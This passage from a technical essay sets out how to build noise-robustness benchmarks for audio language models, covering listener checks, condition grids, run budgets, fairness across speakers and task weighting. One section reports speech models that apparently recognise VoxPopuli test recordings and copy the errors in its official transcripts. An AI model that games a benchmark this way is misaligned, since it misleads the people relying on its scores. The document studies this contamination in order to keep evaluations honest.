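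Tests that count changed answers need a different control. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Changes*, made 600 synthetic city soundscapes and asked which of two sounds was present in each. In one copy of each soundscape, they replaced that sound with the other option. In a second copy, they replaced it with a different recording of the same kind of sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B changed 73% of its answers after the first edit and 12% after the second. The second edit left the correct answer the same, so the 12% measures how often an edit alone can change an answer.

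This experiment also shows a problem with rewarding consistency with the answer for the clean audio, as Zhang, Tian and colleagues do in *SEE*. When the sound changed, the model identified the new sound correctly 84.5% of the time, but consistency scoring would give it only 27%. The same problem could affect *SEE* because it adds crowd and traffic noise to questions about environmental sounds.

For counting questions, the tester must also know what was in the recording before any sounds were added. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of long recordings, adds sounds at roughly 6 to 10 dB and excludes any type of sound the recording might already contain. If a street recording might already include a distant dog, adding a bark would make the correct number of barks uncertain.

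### Checking the answers with listeners

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) doesn't show whether a particular word is still intelligible, so people need to listen to the mixtures. Ayllon and colleagues' method for rating synthetic speech is a good starting point. At least three people hear each clip on headphones, in random order and without knowing which system produced it. For a noise test, listeners should also type their own answers, with "can't tell" as an option, and no listener should hear both the clean and noisy versions of an item.

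Five listeners are noticeably better than three for checking whether an answer is intact. If a question has four options, the tester could require all three listeners, or at least four of five, to get it right. Guessing would pass either rule 1.6% of the time. But if each listener has a 90% chance of hearing the answer, the item passes the three-listener rule 73% of the time and the five-listener rule 92% of the time. Lucky guesses are even rarer when listeners type their answers instead of choosing from options.

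If two of five listeners hear the answer, the evidence for it is neither clearly intact nor clearly missing. The tester should set such items aside before running any models, because choosing them afterwards could favour a particular system. For items with missing evidence, silencing the word is safer than masking it with loud noise, because a model might recover speech that people can't hear, and its correct answer would then be counted as a guess.

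A model judge is a poor substitute for these listeners. Ayllon and colleagues compared models' ratings of expressive synthetic speech with people's and found an average correlation of 0.47, which fell to 0.25 without the tests in which the text or instructions made the intended emotion clear. Model judges did better when they could check the audio against a stated answer, so they are more useful for sorting replies into answers, questions and refusals. People should still check a sample of those decisions.

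### Six groups of tasks

A broad suite could contain these tasks, each with a matched clean version:

| Task | Example | Main score | Extra control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | A remark in a meeting | Word error rate and share of runaway transcripts | Recordings without speech |
| Exact values | A phone number or a dose | Share of values exactly right | Values that context can't reveal |
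| Question answering | A fact from a talk | Accuracy | The same questions without audio |
| Speaker traits | Emotion, or whether two clips have the same speaker | Accuracy compared with chance | A correct transcript without audio |
| Sound and music | The type or number of sounds, or an instrument | Accuracy for the edited scene | Replacement with the same kind of sound |
| Spoken actions | A bank transfer | Success without a forbidden action | Noisy replies to the model's questions |

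A fair suite should cover a range of tasks because skill in one area may not carry over to another. *MAEB* (2026), a benchmark of audio encoders (models that turn audio into vectors), found that encoders trained to match audio with text did well on environmental sounds but were near random on some multilingual speech tasks. Encoders trained on speech showed the opposite pattern. The encoders' benchmark scores also correlated highly with their performance inside audio language models.

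An overall average can hide a serious failure in one group of tasks. In *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (Ivry, 2026), compressing recordings to 1.5 kilobits a second lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on one speech benchmark by 3 points overall but by 25 points on emotion recognition. The same averaging problem applies to background noise, although this example involves compression.

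A single mixture can serve two tasks. Iyer and colleagues put environmental sounds under speech and ask models to identify the sounds, and a tester could use the same file for transcription. The SNR changes sign between these tasks because the target changes. If the speech is 5 dB above a siren, the SNR is 5 dB for transcription and −5 dB for recognising the siren. Testers therefore need to state which sound is the target when they report results.

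Competing speech needs a similar rule, since two people may give different orders. The instructions could identify the user as the first person to speak, or supply a sample of the user's voice.

### A grid of conditions

Suppose each of the six groups has 500 items, enough to detect a loss of about five points under the assumptions used earlier for paired tests. A full grid could look like this:

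| Group | Conditions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Clean recording; no usable audio | 2 |
| Added noise | White noise, one recorded source and four recorded sources, each at 10, 5 and 0 dB | 9 |
| Competing speech | One talker at 10, 5 and 0 dB | 3 |
| Rooms | Two rooms, each with and without one recorded source at 5 dB | 4 |
| Channels | Phone codec, clipping and lost packets | 3 |

The SNR for four sources is based on their total energy, which separates the effect of the number of sources from the effect of loudness. The middle level, 5 dB, is close to the average for speech in babble in the hearing-aid recordings of Smeds and colleagues, so it is a more realistic main test than −5 dB.

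The room conditions can show whether noise and reverberation do extra harm together:

extra loss = loss with both − loss from noise alone − loss from the room alone

If noise alone lowers a model's score by 6 points, room reverberation alone lowers it by 4, and the two together lower it by 15, the combination causes an extra loss of 5 points. The tester should set the signal-to-noise ratio of the combined condition to 5 dB after simulating the room, so that it matches the noise-only condition.

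With 3,000 items and 21 conditions, the grid takes 63,000 runs per model, about four times the 15,637 clips (54.9 hours of audio) in a complete FFASR run. Testing two wordings of every prompt would double the total to 126,000 runs.

Giving each item just one randomly chosen type of damage would save money, since it would take only 6,000 runs, including the clean versions. But each of the 19 damaged conditions would then have only about 26 items per task. The comparison between one source and four would also use different questions, and with so few items, a difference in difficulty could easily hide the effect of the noise.

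It is better to keep every item in the most important conditions and use a fixed subset for the others. The main conditions would be the two baselines, the four kinds of added sound at 5 dB, one room with and without noise, and the phone codec. The other 12 conditions would use 100 items per task:

| Part | Items | Versions of each | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparisons | 3,000 | 9 | 27,000 |
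| Other levels, rooms and channels | 600 | 12 | 7,200 |
| Missing and changed answers | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Recordings on location | 600 | 3 | 1,800 |
| Total | | | 36,600 |

This cuts the total, including the last two parts, by 44% from 65,400 runs. The main comparisons keep all their items. The smaller conditions can show the general shape of a decline but will miss modest losses on individual tasks.

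For the recordings on location, 20 people could each make 30 spoken requests, ten in each of three noisy places, and repeat them in a quiet room. The tester would add noise from each place to the quiet recordings, matching the SNR of the live ones. Comparing results on the quiet recordings with and without added noise shows the effect of that noise. The live recordings can then be compared with the simulated ones to show how much the simulation misses. This part is too small to rank models that perform similarly, but it could reveal that the simulated results are badly wrong.

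Listener checks take the same amount of time no matter how many models are tested. Five people could each check all 600 items with missing or changed answers, plus 100 items per task in each of the seven damaged main conditions. That makes 24,000 judgements, or about 133 hours at 20 seconds each. If many sampled answers in a condition were inaudible, the tester would need to check the rest of that condition too.

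A suite can also be made smaller by dropping whole tasks. *MAEB* reduced a collection of 98 tasks to 30 while trying to keep their variety. Designers of a noise suite should use results on both noisy and clean audio to decide which tasks to drop, because two tasks that produce the same model ranking on clean audio may produce different rankings in noise.

### Recordings that models may already know

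All these comparisons assume that models respond to the audio rather than to a familiar test. In August 2026, Lebryk and colleagues tested this assumption on 11 open speech recognition models, including several audio language models. They checked whether the models repeated the many mistakes in the official transcripts of VoxPopuli, a public collection of European Parliament speeches.

*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, compares 11 models on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings whose official transcripts contain mistakes. The six models with the lowest word error rates repeated 18% to 30% of those mistakes, while none of the other five repeated more than 10%. In one recording, a speaker clearly says "Thank you, Mr. President", but the official transcript omits "Thank you", and so did six of the models. All 11 included the words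 when a synthetic voice unconnected with the parliament read the same sentence.

Some models therefore seem to recognise recordings from the test and adapt their transcripts to it. Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of each clip cut one model's rate of repeated mistakes from 30% to 6%. The researchers don't know how the models learned to do this. The models may have memorised test recordings, or developers may have repeatedly chosen the training methods that scored best on the benchmark.

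Adding noise doesn't reliably solve the problem. With white noise at 10 dB, the rate fell from 22% to 3% for Canary-Qwen but stayed at 29% for Cohere's model. Both outcomes can distort a robustness test:

- If noise stops a model from copying mistakes, it loses an unfair advantage that it had on clean speech. About 3% of the words in the VoxPopuli transcripts are affected. Copying 22% of these mistakes lowers the word error rate by roughly 0.7 points, while copying 3% lowers it by 0.1. About 0.6 points of the apparent loss would then have nothing to do with hearing.
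- If a model still recognises the test in noise, memorised words can hide a real loss.

The evidence that these models fit the benchmark is strong. It comes from several different tests, and corrections by human annotators gave nearly the same ranking as the automatic method. The researchers work at Hume AI, which has an interest in the result because it has its own private benchmark, but the code is public. The exact rates need more caution. On parliamentary recordings from June 2026, after the models' training had ended, the rate for Cohere's model fell to 12%, but Kimi-Audio's rose from 3% on the old recordings to 14%. A rate of about 10% on a new collection therefore doesn't prove contamination.

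A new suite should use speech recorded after the tested models finished training, from speakers who don't appear in public collections. It also needs a small public set so that developers can check their software and answer format. At each release, the tester can repeat the checks for copied mistakes and silenced numbers on both clean and noisy audio.

Private test recordings can still favour some developers. The two companies that supplied Hugging Face's private sets also sell speech data for training. Hugging Face asked them not to give customers the test recordings, but training on similar recordings from the same supplier could help a model. Hugging Face therefore gives each supplier equal weight in the private average and leaves the private sets out of the main ranking by default.

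### Whose speech to record

*AHELM* tests fairness to speakers in two ways. One changes the speaker's sex while keeping the words the same and checks whether the result changes. The other compares results across groups in ordinary recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcription results differed statistically significantly between groups, while those of most of the other 16 systems did not. This is weak evidence against Gemini in particular, since about one system in 17 would cross the usual 5% threshold by chance.

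A noise suite should run both tests on clean and noisy speech. If one group's error rate rises from 5% to 15% and another's from 10% to 20%, noise has raised both rates by ten points, but the second group still gets worse service. If the second group's rate rises to 30% instead, noise has also widened the gap.

The number of speakers matters more than the number of clips from each. Suppose noise lowers the model's score by a different amount for each speaker in a group, with a standard deviation of six points. With five speakers, the standard error of the group's average drop is 6/√5, or 2.7 points, even if each speaker records thousands of sentences. With 40 speakers, it falls to 0.9. FFASR has 15 speakers, which is enough to compare rooms but far too few to compare accents.

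Setting the same SNR for every speaker can also hide a disadvantage. If one person speaks 6 dB more quietly than another in the same café, their speech reaches the microphone at an SNR 6 dB lower. Raising the quieter voice to match the louder one tests whether a model performs worse on that voice for reasons other than loudness, but it removes the effect of loudness. A second test, with both voices at their original levels and the same noise level, would restore that effect.

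*AHELM* also includes questions designed to reveal stereotypes. A man or woman says something like "I need to backspace that error", and the model must choose whether the speaker is more likely to be a programmer or a typist, or answer that it's unclear. Adding noise would show whether models rely more on the speaker's apparent sex when some words are inaudible.

Each extra language adds 6,000 runs if the suite tests 500 items on four tasks (transcription, exact values, questions and spoken actions) under three conditions (clean speech, one recorded noise source and the phone codec). Five more languages would add 30,000 runs and nearly double the suite's total. Even so, testing a few languages with matched noise would be more informative about robustness than testing dozens with clean speech alone.

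Native speakers should write the items, because a translated question may sound odd or contain names that local users would never say. Error rates aren't directly comparable across languages, especially when one is based on words and another on characters. It would be fairer to compare each model's drop in performance under noise with that of human listeners in the same language.

### Equal treatment for models and cascades

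*AHELM* uses the same prompts and settings for every model, which prevents testers from favouring one. But it found that open models were generally worse at following instructions, which lowered their scores. Scores from a shared prompt therefore partly reflect how well a model responds to that wording. A fair suite could also let developers submit their own prompt after trying it on the public items. Reporting both results would show how much a better prompt could raise a model's poor score.

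Every system should receive the same audio file, at the same loudness and sampling rate. Some commercial services may reduce noise on their servers, and testers may be unable to turn this off. Their results reflect the whole product, so the fairest comparison is with an open model that also has a denoiser. Testers should also run the open model without the denoiser, since denoising often makes results worse.

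Cascades belong in the suite as comparison systems. The best one in *AHELM* came sixth of 17 overall, although it passed only a transcript to its language model and cascades did poorly at tasks such as identifying music. Ideally, the suite would include one cascade with the same language model as the audio model, as in Billa's study, and another built from the best parts available. The matched cascade helps show whether direct access to the sound is useful in noise, and the stronger one shows whether a buyer has a better option.

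A fair suite should report response time beside the scores, because a model that takes a minute to answer may be excellent for analysing recordings but useless in a phone call. Iyer and colleagues measure response time on all their tasks.

### Weights for different uses

No single set of task weights suits every user. In *RSA-Bench*, with one outdoor sound added, Qwen3-Omni averages 68.1% and Qwen-Turbo 63.1% when the five tasks other than transcription count equally. Someone who wants help with recorded lectures might instead give 60% of the weight to questions about a passage, 40% to spoken instructions and none to the other tasks. Qwen-Turbo then leads by 77.8% to 76.6%, although a gap that small could be due to chance.

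A suite can publish an equally weighted average as its default and let readers change the weights. Hugging Face lets users choose which datasets count towards the average on its leaderboard, and shows how each model's rank changes. Anyone buying a system should choose the weights before looking at the results, to avoid choosing weights that favour a model they already prefer.

Weights alone aren't enough when a failure is serious, because a high score for recognising music could offset errors in bank transfers. Ivry's method avoids this by setting a maximum loss for every group of tasks. It uses 20% of the recordings to choose a setting and the other 80% to check it. The result can be a pass, a fail or not enough evidence.

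The third outcome may be common. In one of Ivry's tests, a setting that kept about 88% of the audio reduced accuracy on speech questions by 4.7 points, just inside the five-point limit. But even with 1,991 recordings, the plausible range was 2.6 to 6.7 points, so the setting could not be approved. A suite with 500 items per task can detect many five-point losses, but often cannot rule one out.
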